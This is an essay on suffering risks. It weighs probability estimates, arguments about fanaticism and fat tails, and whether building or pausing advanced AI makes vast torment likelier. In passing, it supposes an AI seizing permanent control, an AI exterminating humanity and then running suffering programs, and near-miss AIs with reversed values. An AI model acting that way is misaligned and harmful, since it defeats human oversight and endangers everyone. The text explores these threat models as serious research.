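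Few people have published a number for the chance of vast suffering. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a forum post, observes that people now commonly ask technology leaders for their "P(doom)", or probability of catastrophe, and argues that people should also ask for their "P(suffering)".

Most writers on s-risks describe the probability in words rather than numbers. Daniel argued in his talk that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, and Sotala and Gloor called the two comparably likely. Baumann leaves the likelihood of his scenarios open. The Center for Reducing Suffering says that nobody can calculate a precise figure, but it seems unreasonable to treat the chance as low enough to neglect.

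The nearest thing to an estimate comes from Caviola and Saad, who asked participants whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad on the whole, ten years after the first one. The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). Of the 52 people who answered, 20% expected a negative total.

The 20% is the proportion of people who expected a negative total, not the probability that anyone gave to one, so multiplying it by the 73% chance that digital minds will exist, which gives about 15%, doesn't estimate the chance of vast digital suffering. A negative total could also be only slightly negative, and ten years may be too short for an s-risk. The answers don't set an upper limit on the risk either, because a positive total could still include an enormous amount of torment.

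Suppose Lena accepts the survey's 73% chance that digital minds will be created, but thinks the chance of vast digital suffering is below one in a million. She must then think that digital minds, if created, have less than about a 1.4 in a million chance of leading to it. If she distrusts the survey and puts the chance of creating digital minds at only 1%, she must still put the chance that they lead to vast suffering below 1 in 10,000. Digital minds don't exist yet, but she would need to be very confident that people will notice and prevent their suffering, or that they will never become widespread.

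Yudkowsky objects that nobody can give every strange claim a probability of one in a million. This objection is weaker here, because vast digital suffering is a broad possibility that covers many scenarios. It is stronger against a claim about a particular amount of suffering, and critics of s-risk arguments reply that the most extreme amounts account for most of the expected value.

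## The charge that the argument runs on open-ended tails

Someone can argue that vast suffering is likely enough to matter by pointing to a broad class of bad futures, most of them near the lower end of what counts as an s-risk. They can then illustrate the stakes with the worst futures in that class, which are far less likely. Combining the probability of the whole class with the stakes of its worst futures makes preventing s-risks seem to matter more than anything else, although no single future is both that likely and that bad.

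A critic can object that such an argument gets its force from the part of the distribution where nobody has evidence and there is always room for a larger number. In its strongest form, this charge makes four claims:

- The size of the imagined outcome does the work that evidence should do.
- When someone challenges the conclusion, the defender can always add a worse scenario.
- What matters is how much an act changes the probability of the outcome, and that change may be tiny even if the outcome is fairly likely.
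- The argument counts extreme bads but leaves out equally speculative goods.

Philosophers have mostly made these points about the case for preventing human extinction. Some of the clearest doubts about s-risks in particular come from people who work on reducing them.

### Size in place of evidence

Gregory Lewis defends acting on one-in-a-million risks, but in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* he also warns against "reckless appeals to astronomical stakes", by which he means the claim that the future is so large that we can basically ignore the probability of affecting it. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰ lives has the same expected value as saving 10²⁰ lives for certain, but he finds it counterintuitive to treat the two as equivalent.

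Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, challenges the large numbers themselves. He models only extinction and takes no position on other catastrophes, including s-risks. One of his objections is that estimates of the future population often describe how many people *could* live rather than how many are likely to. MacAskill pictures a future of 50 quadrillion people on Earth. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, which is less than a millionth as many.

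Estimates of how many minds a star could support have the same weakness, since they describe only what is physically possible. But the evidence about birth rates doesn't transfer to digital minds, because their number would depend on how many copies someone wanted to run. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his population models, and notes that digital populations programmed to value expansion may be far more likely than humans to fill the space available.

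Thorstad also points out that a long future is unlikely if every century brings a serious risk of extinction. If that risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries after this one, however long the Earth stays habitable. A similar calculation applies to torment. If whatever keeps it going has a 1% chance of breaking down each century, the torment lasts 100 centuries on average, even if the stars could power it for billions of years.

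This correction is less reliable when the breakdown rate is uncertain. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk of a breakdown is 20% per century and a 10% chance that it is only 0.1%. The torment lasts five centuries on average in the first case and 1,000 in the second, so the overall average is about 105 centuries, and about 96% of that comes from the less likely case. People also disagree about how much Thorstad's corrections matter for extinction, and *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) rejects his conclusion that they weaken the case for preventing it.

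Baumann (2021), in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, asks how much the tail contributes to expected suffering. He suggests treating the amount of future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. This gives a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve. The curve's spread, σ, determines how much of the expected suffering comes from the worst cases.

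| σ | Share of expected suffering from the worst 1% of futures | Share from the worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.009% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 4% |
| 4 | 95% | 23% |

Baumann doesn't estimate σ, but he doubts it's clear that plausible futures span more than about six orders of magnitude. If that range covers 99% of futures, σ is about 2.7. The worst 1% then contain about 64% of expected suffering, and the worst one in a million contain about 2%. On this model, a small minority of futures dominates expected suffering, but those futures aren't improbable enough for a sensible person to ignore.

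However, another model can agree about the worst 1% of futures and disagree about everything beyond it. According to Baumann, research on war suggests that the number of casualties follows a Pareto distribution, which has a fatter tail. If future suffering followed one with an index of 1.1, the worst 1% of futures would contain about 66% of it, nearly the same as before, but the worst one in a million would contain about 28%. Nobody has observations that could distinguish these two models of future suffering, so the critic is right that conclusions about such rare futures depend on the choice of curve.

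Baumann concludes that common sense supports only a moderate focus on worst cases. People prepare for severe earthquakes, for example, but they don't organise their lives around one that kills half the population. He would spend a significant share of resources on the worst outcomes and the rest on others. He is more willing to believe that extremes dominate if the calculation includes uncertainty about the size of the universe or about whether we live in a simulation, but he thinks this calculation is arguably less relevant to what people should do.

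### Adding a worse scenario

If a critic says that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a billion victims is too small to matter, a defender can reply by supposing a trillion trillion victims instead. The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) uses the premise behind this reply, that any outcome can be made better or worse, in a general argument about small probabilities. Tarsney considers the premise very plausible and doesn't present it as a criticism of work on s-risks.

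The premise is about which outcomes are possible, and it doesn't show that anyone has underestimated the expected suffering. A complete estimate gives some probability to every level of suffering, including those that nobody has mentioned. If the defender's total goes up because somebody raised an objection, either the earlier estimate was incomplete or the new one is wrong. A defender can avoid this by stating probabilities for the whole range of outcomes before making the comparison, and changing them only in response to evidence.

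This is harder to do with dangers nobody has thought of yet, such as the undiscovered routes to vast suffering that the Center for Reducing Suffering mentions. A critic can fairly complain that no discovery could count against them, because ruling out one route doesn't rule out the unknown ones. The Center asks people to give s-risks "proportional moral weight", though it doesn't say how much that is, and it doesn't use the unknown routes to claim that s-risks eclipse every other moral concern.

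Even if the distribution of future suffering has a fat tail, a few horrifying scenarios don't necessarily deserve all the attention. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* illustrates this with word frequencies. In a standard collection of American English, 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, make up half of the text. If sources of future suffering followed the same pattern, addressing half of the problem would still mean dealing with 135 sources. Slightly reducing many of them could do more good than trying to prevent the worst one, particularly since people may be wrong about which one is worst.

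Baumann makes the related point that even if the worst outcomes dominate expected suffering, people can reject wagers on particular scenarios because those wagers overlook unforeseen ways things could go badly. This answers a critic who objects to escalating stories, but it doesn't help if a fat tail has already made expected suffering infinite.

### The chance of making a difference

Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. He assumed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Thorstad replies that this reduction is larger than it sounds. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need to bring its risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many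 people who worry about the long-term future put the risk this century at 15 to 20%.

Thorstad adds that people today may be able to reduce the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but probably can't do much about the risk in distant centuries. He applies this to a published estimate that spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% would save years of life for 12.5 cents to $5 each. Including a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes raises the cost to $50–$200 a year of life. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250–$1,000, compared with about $100 for the best health charities.

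The same reasoning applies to suffering. Suppose that vast suffering has a 1% chance of starting in each of the next 100 centuries, and that researchers manage to reduce this century's chance to 0.9%. This impressive reduction lowers the chance that vast suffering starts at some point only from about 63.40% to 63.36%, because each later generation can still make the mistake that this one avoided.

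Their work would matter much more if this century settled what happens in later centuries, for example because one AI system took permanent control. Thorstad discusses a similar idea about extinction, the Time of Perils hypothesis that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He thinks this hypothesis is the only clearly viable way to reconcile a high current risk with astronomical value from reducing it, but he doubts that it is true. Someone who claims that a small group can greatly change the long-run chance of vast suffering needs a comparable claim about our time.

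In his 2020 overview, Baumann raises a similar worry about influence. If the future is long, vast numbers of people will shape it, so each person's share of influence shrinks as the number of lives at stake grows. He says one can argue that the two effects cancel exactly unless we are in an exceptional position. But he also gives a reason to think we are in one, since we can influence later generations and they can't influence us.

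Tarsney shows why a defender can't answer the critic by saying that the overall danger is large, even if any one person's effect on it is small. Suppose Mira can either definitely spare someone a year of torment or lower the chance of vast torment by one in a million. In one version, she lowers that chance from one in a million to zero. In another, she lowers it from 30% to 29.9999%. Vast torment is much more probable in the second version, but she makes the same difference. Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds it fanatical to give up the certain benefit in cases like the first will feel the same about cases like the second. He also thinks that most real choices, including whether to vote, resemble the second.

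But if Mira always takes the certain benefit, she can end up making things far worse. Suppose the world contains two million years of torment, with no chance of anything worse. Someone offers to remove one of those years if she lets the chance of a trillion-year torment rise by one in a million. She accepts, and keeps accepting similar offers. After a million trades, she has removed a million years of torment and made a trillion years of it certain.

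Tarsney proves more generally that nobody can fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism in choices like Mira's without giving up the principle that preferences never go round in a circle, a weak dominance principle, or the premise that any outcome can be made better or worse. He also argues that limiting utility, or ignoring the tails of a gamble, doesn't necessarily make someone less fanatical about small changes to middling probabilities. So a critic can't just say that the difference is tiny. Tarsney thinks people who dislike fanaticism should favour a view that lets them leave some of these options unranked, which would allow Mira to have no preference either way.

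The critic has a stronger case when it isn't clear whether an act makes things better or worse. Tarsney mentions that if history is very sensitive to small changes, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. Thorstad suspects that the calculations contain more errors than the three he found, so people may remain largely clueless about the value of trying to reduce existential risk. Mira knew that her act would reduce the chance of torment by one in a million. Someone who can't tell whether an act would raise or lower the chance by that much doesn't have her reason to act.

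### Counting only the bad tail

In an online question-and-answer session (AMA) with Baumann on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that people who prioritise s-risks mostly agree with others about the facts. The participant said that most of the suffering-focused people they know accept that there is a small chance that AI-powered space settlement will lead to futures "highly optimized for happiness". On many moral views, this small chance of vast value dominates the expected value of the future.

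If so, an argument based only on the chance of vast torment leaves out something that could reverse its conclusion. If a vastly good future is 100 times as likely as an equally extreme bad one, someone who maximises expected value has to count suffering more than 100 times as heavily as happiness before the bad tail outweighs the good one. If the good future is twice as likely, they have to count suffering more than twice as heavily. The size of the two futures doesn't matter as long as it is equal.

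Defenders can meet this objection by stating the premise that justifies giving priority to suffering. Baumann says this priority can rest either on ethics or on expectations about how the future will go. People have a reason to leave out the good tail if they think no amount of happiness can make up for extreme torment, or that there is a limit on how good a future can be but not on how bad it can be. But these are substantial moral claims, and someone who rejects them can't be expected to accept the conclusion just because the numbers are large. Defenders also can't assume that the two tails cancel, as Hiller and Hasan think the mugger's offer does, because the chance of an ideal future may not match the chance of a terrible one.

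Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* points out that discussions of s-risk usually consider how much suffering human civilisation might cause. But alien civilisations might also cause vast suffering, some of which humans could conceivably prevent, so the possible effects of human survival have a tail in each direction. The Center tentatively concludes that, on a wide range of impartial values, it is safest to focus mostly on improving the quality of humanity's future. Anyone who includes human-made torment in other galaxies in their estimate can hardly dismiss alien torment as too speculative, even though including it makes the overall effect of survival less certain.

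### A test with three limits

To check how much an argument depends on its tail, a reader can repeat the calculation with the worst outcome capped at 10, then 1,000, then one million times as bad as extinction, and see at which cap the conclusion changes.

Suppose a foundation can fund one of two programmes. The first would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. The second would lower the chance of mass torment, which its supporters say would be at least a million times as bad as extinction. The table gives the second programme's value divided by the first's, so the second is better when the number is above 1.

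| Reduction in the chance of mass torment | Limit of 10 extinctions | Limit of 1,000 extinctions | Limit of 1 million extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

In the top row, the programme against torment wins under every limit. Its supporters only have to show that mass torment is more than twice as bad as extinction, so they don't need astronomical numbers. In the one-in-a-billion row, they have to show both that torment is at least 100,000 times as bad as extinction and that the programme reduces the chance of torment by about one in a billion. If they have overestimated that reduction by a factor of 20, the programme loses even under the highest limit. In the bottom row, it wins only if the limit is above 100 million extinctions.

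The calculation should still include outcomes worse than the limit, but count them as exactly as bad as the limit. Leaving them out would make vast suffering look less likely than it is. The same limit should apply to good outcomes, or the test will favour whichever side has no limit. People should settle their probabilities before they choose a limit, since otherwise they could adjust the probabilities until the conclusion holds.

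People also need to say what they mean by an extinction. For someone who counts only the deaths of people alive at the time, ten extinctions are about as bad as 80 billion deaths. If they also count the loss of 10¹⁶ future lives, a limit of ten extinctions allows an outcome as bad as losing 10¹⁷ lives, so even the lowest limit is astronomical when measured in lives.

An argument can fail the test and still be right. People who accept negative fanaticism think very bad outcomes should count in full, and they will say that the limits remove the most important part of the problem. But the test does identify the premise they have to defend. An argument that still works with a limit of ten extinctions can persuade people who reject fanaticism. One that works only with a limit of a million requires them to accept both an extreme judgement about badness and a very precise estimate of a tiny change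 in probability.

### Caution without huge numbers

Knutsson argues for caution without multiplying a probability by an enormous amount of suffering. He starts from the ethics of risk, the study of when it is acceptable to expose people to possible harm. In his view, imposing a risk on others always needs a justification, and it isn't enough that other people will benefit more than the victims lose.

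He considers a risk especially hard to justify if the possible harm is extreme, the people exposed to it haven't consented, and somebody else benefits. It is even harder to justify if the person who benefits also decides to take the risk. He gives the example of someone who risks another person's life to make a fortune for himself. By contrast, a hermit who goes for a dangerous swim risks only his own life, and his death would affect nobody else.

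Knutsson also distinguishes reducing something bad from providing a *pure benefit*, which doesn't reduce anything bad. It seems right to drive an injured person to hospital a little too fast if treatment will save them from chronic pain, even though this slightly increases the risk to pedestrians. It would be much harder to justify driving that way only to make someone's pleasure more intense.

He applies these ideas to efforts to settle space and create vast numbers of happy beings. If the project goes wrong, some of those beings may suffer extremely. The victims can't consent in advance, and the happy ones would receive a pure benefit, since they would miss nothing if they were never created. They also can't tell the victims that the gamble might have paid off for them, because a terrible future and a wonderful one would probably contain different individuals. The victims would be bearing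 a risk for the sake of people who never came to exist.

Knutsson concludes that efforts to prevent extinction or create positive value should generally be limited to those that also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least don't increase it. This conclusion doesn't depend on disvalue being unlimited, because his objections to imposing the risk would apply even with only a million victims, which is far too few for an s-risk.

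Knutsson expects the main objection to the argument to be that resources used to prevent future suffering could help people who are suffering now. Some people may also think that someone suffering in front of us has a special claim on our empathy. He doesn't accept this as a reason to reject a strong focus on s-risks, but he wants significant resources to go to present suffering, so he looks for measures that serve both purposes. For instance, helping the victims of a war of aggression to defend themselves relieves suffering now and might discourage later wars.

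Pure benefits are also hard to find. Knutsson admits that even entertainment may reduce boredom or frustration. New technology that helps people settle space might also cure diseases, which makes developing it more like the drive to the hospital. We then again have to compare how much suffering the technology would prevent with how much it would risk, and how probable each is.

It is also unclear whether people impose a risk when they fail to do something. Knutsson thinks it would be a stretch to say that adults who decide not to have a child impose on others the risks that the child would have reduced. He doesn't rely on the distinction between acts and omissions, because he regards it as unsettled. But if omissions count as much as acts, a government that blocks a useful technology also exposes people to harm without their consent, and the case for caution becomes weaker.

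The argument may also rule out too much, including having children. Every child faces some chance of extreme suffering and can't agree to it beforehand. Knutsson also lists the happy existence of a newly created person as a possible pure benefit. Having a child is less objectionable than his space example in one respect, because the person who bears the risk also gets the benefit. Still, he regards not creating beings as an exceptionally effective way to prevent disasters in their lives. Many people will take that as a reason to doubt his principles.

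Finally, Knutsson doesn't say how small a risk has to be before it stops mattering. If any increase in the risk of large-scale suffering makes a project unacceptable, an increase of one in 10³⁰ is enough to forbid it, much as it would be under maximin. But he describes the need for justification as a hurdle, and he thinks it acceptable to put pedestrians at slightly greater risk to get an injured person to hospital. On that reading, a good enough reason can make a small enough risk acceptable, but people still have to judge what counts as small enough.

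## Whether to build or pause AI under each view

In the earlier example, a government chooses between building an advanced AI system now and pausing. Building leads to a better future if all goes well, but it carries a higher risk of extinction and is ten times as likely as pausing to cause mass torment, which is as bad as D extinctions. The choice depends on how the government treats the small chance of torment.

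| View | Assumption | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Count all suffering in full | Badness has no limit | Build if D is below about 327,000, pause if it is above |
| Give the worst outcomes extra weight | Buchak's theory with r(q) = q² | Build if D is below about 112,000, pause if it is above |
| Put a floor on utility | Floor at 1,000 extinctions | Build at every D |
| Put a floor on utility | Floor at 10 million extinctions | Build if the torment scores as less than 327,000 extinctions, pause if it scores as more |
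| Lower the probabilities | Both chances of torment are a thousand times smaller | Build if D is below about 327 million, pause if it is above |
| Lower the probabilities | Both chances fall in proportion as D rises above 1,000 | Build at every D |
| Ignore tiny chances | Threshold of 1 in 100,000 | Build at every D |
| Deny that the chance is tiny | 1% if we build, 0.1% if we pause | Build if D is below about 32, pause if it is above |
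| Maximin | Both options allow the same torment | Tie, or build if the next-worst outcomes break the tie |
| Maximin | Pausing rules out torment | Pause if D is above 1 |
| Any of these | The two chances of torment are swapped | Build at every D, after breaking any tie |

In the row where the chance of torment falls in proportion as D rises, building has a one-in-a-million chance of torment when D is 1,000 and a one-in-a-billion chance when D is a million. Torment therefore adds 0.001 to building's expected loss at every value of D, far too little to cancel its lead of 0.294.

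We can't tell from someone's opinion of fanaticism whether they would build or pause AI. Suppose the torment would be as bad as a million extinctions. A fanatic would pause, but so would someone who counts no outcome as worse than 10 million extinctions, or someone who puts the chance of torment at 1%. Another fanatic would build if they thought both chances were a thousand times smaller.

The choice between building and pausing AI depends more on whether badness keeps growing, how fast the probability of torment falls as the amount of torment rises, and which option is more likely to cause it.

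### Whether badness keeps growing

People can choose between building and pausing by deciding whether any amount of torment could be more than 327,000 times as bad as extinction, without deciding whether badness has a limit. One test is whether they would accept certain extinction to avoid a 1 in 327,000 chance of the worst torment they can describe. Someone who would refuse however bad the torment was thinks badness has a limit, and one low enough that they would build.

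A person's answer may depend on how we ask the question. Someone who refused the trade might still agree, each time the number of victims doubles, that the outcome has become twice as bad. After nineteen doublings, a torment that began as bad as one extinction is past the break-even figure. The person then has to say at which doubling their judgement changed, or accept the trade.

People also need to agree on whether the loss from extinction includes future lives or only the lives of people alive at the time. That question alone can make two people's values of D differ by a factor of more than a million, even if they agree about how bad the torment is.

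Research on AI won't settle whether there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. Neuroscientists might find out whether pain has a maximum intensity, but even if it does, more victims would still make the total worse. The available evidence consists of arguments about consistency, which mostly favour a limit, and judgements about particular cases, such as gambles involving outcomes near the limit, which mostly count against one.

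### How fast the probability falls

Suppose each size of torment in the earlier series is ten times worse than the one before, and pausing is a tenth as likely as building to cause each size. The comparison then favors building if each size is 20 times rarer than the last, and pausing if each is only five times rarer.

If physics limits torment to something as bad as 10⁵⁰ extinctions, pausing comes out better when each size of disaster is less than about 9.4 times rarer than the size before it, and building comes out better when it is more than that. Nobody could tell a factor of 9 from a factor of 10 by observation, particularly for disasters that have never happened.

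Some evidence would change the overall probability without changing how fast it falls. For example, suppose every route to torment requires software that can suffer. If researchers halved their estimate of the chance that software can suffer, both torment probabilities would halve, and the break-even figure in the single-size example would double to about 653,000 extinctions.

Evidence about how fast the probability falls as disasters get larger would have to come from the factors that make them larger, such as how many copies of a system companies typically run, how long cruel institutions last, and how quickly outsiders discover and stop them. But this evidence is mostly about smaller disasters. A cautious decision-maker could first check whether pausing is better when they count only torment of the sizes this evidence covers. If pausing is better only when they include much larger sizes,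 the choice depends on a guess about how fast the probability falls at those sizes.

### How sure anyone can be that pausing is safer

Building is the better choice throughout the table if pausing is more likely than building to cause torment. Which option is more likely to cause torment therefore matters more than how large the difference is, and people who study suffering risks are unsure which one it is.

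In *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024), Magnus Vinding, who writes on ethical views that give priority to reducing suffering, objects to the usual assumption that humanity either loses control of AI and goes extinct, which is bad, or keeps control, which is good. He argues that people in control of AI could also cause terrible suffering. He cites Brian Tomasik's estimate of a 52% chance that human-controlled AGI (artificial general intelligence) would lead to less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AGI.

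Suppose someone is sure that one option is ten times as likely as the other to cause torment, as in the example, but isn't sure which one.

| Confidence that pausing is the safer option | D at which pausing becomes better |
|---|---|
| 100% | 327,000 |
| 90% | 408,000 |
| 70% | 817,000 |
| 52% | 8.2 million |
| 50% or less | Never |

Tomasik's figure is about human control, which a pause doesn't guarantee. Even if it did, someone who shared his estimate and had no other reason to think pausing safer would pause only if the torment were 25 times as bad. If badness is unlimited, 51% confidence is still enough for some D. Someone who puts the floor at a million extinctions would build if they were 52% confident, but would pause if they were 90% confident and the torment came close enough to the floor.

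### How building could make torment more likely

Digital minds can suffer only if someone creates them. In general, the more systems companies build before anyone knows how to recognise suffering, the more likely they are to cause it by accident.

Safety work doesn't necessarily remove this danger. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that deserve moral concern, it will be extremely hard to keep control of them without mistreating them. Engineers may want to confine a powerful system, deceive it during tests and shut it down if it misbehaves. These precautions are sensible if the system has no feelings, but could seriously wrong it if it does. With more time, developers could look for ways to avoid both losing control and mistreating the system.

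Competition to build AI makes careless work more likely. Knutsson lists avoiding AI arms races among the measures that writers on s-risks have proposed, and he considers conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor for s-risks. An agreed pause might slow such a race, but if only one country or company paused, its rivals would have little reason to slow down.

A pause could raise or lower the risk of a near miss, an AI whose values are almost right. Extra years of research should help if a rushed project is more likely to make such a mistake. But the risk is highest when alignment partly succeeds. If current methods are still far short of that point, a short pause could produce just enough progress to reach it, though a longer one might get us past it.

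In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik suggests that people who worry about near misses probably have better options than increasing or reducing ordinary alignment research. They could directly study how to avoid near misses, for instance by designing systems so that a small error cannot turn a good goal into its opposite. A pause used for this work would do more to prevent torment than one used only to improve control.

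Tomasik also compares mistakes in an AI's values with gradual changes in human values. Human brains are similar, and he finds it hard to imagine most people wanting to create as much suffering as possible any time soon. An AI could lack human instincts, so an error in its values might have no natural limit. But many religious people have believed that eternal torture is a just punishment, and he has noticed vengeful feelings among modern liberals too. His comparison slightly favours keeping people in charge, which is consistent with a figure just above 50%.

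### How pausing could make torment more likely

A pause might change who builds the most powerful systems, because careless developers could take the lead if only careful ones stop. A pause could also give more groups time to reach the frontier, and threats might be more likely among several rival AI systems than under a single dominant one. Supporters of a worldwide pause can reply that it would stop the careless developers too, but that depends on whether anyone can enforce it.

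Suppose building now has a one-in-a-million chance of causing torment. A pause that lasts until developers are ready lowers that chance to one in ten million. If the pause collapses, a less careful developer takes the lead, and the chance of torment rises to one in 100,000. Pausing is safer only if the pause has more than a 91% chance of lasting. If a collapse would only double the original risk, the pause needs more than a 53% chance of lasting.

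A government that could enforce a pause by monitoring the world's computers could also misuse that power, and a permanent authoritarian regime is itself a possible route to vast suffering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extinction risk from AI, published a proposal called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, concede that their agreement would create some ways for authoritarian power to grow, but they think the risk would be smaller than on the current path.

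A pause could also waste time, because some questions about whether advanced systems can suffer may be impossible to study until someone builds one. If researchers learn little during a pause while companies keep adding computers, developers might be able to run far more copies of the first dangerous system when the pause ends. The benefit of a pause also depends on whether people become more compassionate in the meantime. Tomasik thinks it plausible that human values will keep improving for at least the next few decades, partly because he expects belief in traditional religious teachings to decline. A later start would put people with better values in charge if he is right, but people with worse values if the trend is the other way.

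Suffering that already exists would continue during a pause. In *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, the Center for Reducing Suffering writes that AI could help us substantially reduce suffering, but could also increase it on an astronomical scale by intensifying conflict or concentrating power. AI might speed up medical research or make meat grown from cells cheap enough to replace factory farms, so each year of delay could prolong suffering that AI would have reduced. Someone who thinks the possible torment is as bad as a billion extinctions would give this prolonged suffering very little weight in comparison, but it might matter more than the torment to someone who thinks no outcome can be worse than 1,000 extinctions.

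### What would settle the direction

A particular pause is easier to judge than pausing in general, because observers can find out whether an agreement covers every developer able to build advanced systems, whether inspectors can detect cheating, and who would probably lead if the agreement failed. The history of arms control gives some evidence of how often such agreements last, though software is easier to hide than missiles.

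Researchers could also improve the evidence about near misses by testing whether systems with almost the right goals tend to fail mildly or disastrously. The case for waiting would become weaker, at least on that point, if they found that small errors in a system's values usually cause small harms, and stronger if they found that such errors often reverse a goal.

No experiment can compare the next thousand years with and without a pause. But a decision-maker who counts all suffering in full doesn't need a precise estimate, as long as they have enough evidence to be confident about the direction of the effect and D is large enough to outweigh the other advantages of building.

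### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Someone who is especially afraid of terrible futures might wonder whether preventing extinction is a good idea. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows that a mildly risk-averse version of the usual reasoning about the long-term future recommends hastening extinction. He compares donations to two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to bring about a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end to humanity.

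He measures value in years of extremely happy life and assumes that the worst future is as bad as the best one is good. Each donation changes the probabilities by a few ten-billionths.

| Future | Value | Chance without a donation | Change from the Happy Future Fund | Change from the Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 units | −2 units |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹³ | Almost all the rest | +2 units | −2 units |
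| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 units | +6 units |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 unit | −2 units |

The Happy Future Fund makes the miserable future slightly more likely, because its work could help humanity survive without making people happy. It still has the higher expected value, since it adds three units to the chance of the best future and only one to the chance of the worst.

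Pettigrew then uses Buchak's theory with the risk function r(q) = qⁿ. He takes n above 1.5, which describes someone who would rather see 35 new species of bird for certain than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none. With n at about 1.5, a small change in the chance of the worst future counts about 1,000 times as much as the same change in the chance of the best one, because the weight given to a small change depends on the slope of the function, which is about 1.5 near certainty and 0.0015 near one in a million. The three extra units of the best future then count for far less than the one extra unit of the worst, so the Happy Future Fund does harm and the Quiet End Foundation does good.

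On these numbers, the ranking is the same even with an exponent of 1.1, which represents very mild caution. Someone with that exponent would take 47 species for certain over a 50% chance of 100.

Pettigrew also argues that people who are not risk-averse should follow this reasoning. He imagines a climber leading seven others, all roped together, deciding whether to attempt a dangerous section. Three of the eight would rather turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm other people, the cautious ones deserve extra weight. Many future people would presumably be cautious, so he thinks everyone may have to choose as though they were cautious themselves. In the abstract of a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he expects many readers to take the conclusion as proof that a premise is wrong,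 and says that he is agnostic.

There is good reason to reject hastening extinction as a way to avoid a miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that people could instead work against permanent totalitarianism, factory farming and war. For any given reduction in the chance of a miserable future, it is better to make a good future more likely than to make extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also argue that trying to hasten extinction could make a miserable future more likely, because nobody could persuade everyone to stop having children and the attempt would probably need violent means, such as weapons for a great war.

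They doubt the climbing example too. The leader may have to turn back because she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent, whatever their attitude to risk. Giving extra weight to cautious people also has strange results when a choice affects who will exist. In one of their cases, a person can have a child now, who would have an uncertain life and grow up cautious, or a different child later, who would have a merely satisfied life and grow up bold. Each child's attitude to risk favours having the other, so whichever child the parent has, they should have had the other one. The problem would be worse with digital minds, because their makers might choose how cautious they were.

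An AI that killed everyone might go on to run programs that can suffer, using them for its own purposes, so human extinction could lead to vast suffering. This is an objection to extending Pettigrew's argument to AI by saying that the extinction risk from building it is acceptable because extinction prevents a miserable future.

Whether risk aversion favours building or pausing depends on the probabilities. In the build-or-pause example, it lowers the break-even point because pausing makes both extinction and torment less likely. If the two torment probabilities were swapped, risk aversion would strengthen the case for building.

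### What people have said about a pause

Vinding thinks it is highly uncertain, on almost any impartial set of values, whether any realistic pause would be good overall, and he considers most advocates of a pause overconfident. He doesn't oppose campaigning for one, but he thinks other work would probably reduce suffering more, such as persuading more people to care about s-risks or doing safety research aimed at the worst outcomes. He considers preventing horrific futures about equally urgent whether AIs or humans are in control.

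A guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a reason to favour such targeted work. It describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than extinction but very neglected, and suggests that preventing them may be easier than fully solving alignment. If that is right, a small team might greatly reduce the risk of torment without slowing AI. But this would work only if developers adopted the team's methods, and developers in a race have less reason to do so.

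In 2026, Leighton and Veldran urged governments and AI developers to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally around compassionate values. These recommendations could apply with or without a pause, but they would make a pause more useful, because human control alone would not change the values that people give an AI.

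Under Knutsson's rule on preventing extinction, a pause is acceptable only if it doesn't make torment more likely. Knutsson also finds something selfish in a group that ensures its own survival by putting future beings in greater danger. That criticism could apply to people who support a pause to save themselves, and to people who want to build AI quickly to cure their own diseases.

The most detailed proposal for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts from the risk of extinction. It cites a common estimate of around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, the same figure the example uses for building AI. It also mentions strong public support and a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done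 safely and controllably". In their abstract, Scher and colleagues name extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse among the dangers. Misuse could include deliberate cruelty, but they do not list futures worse than extinction as a separate danger.

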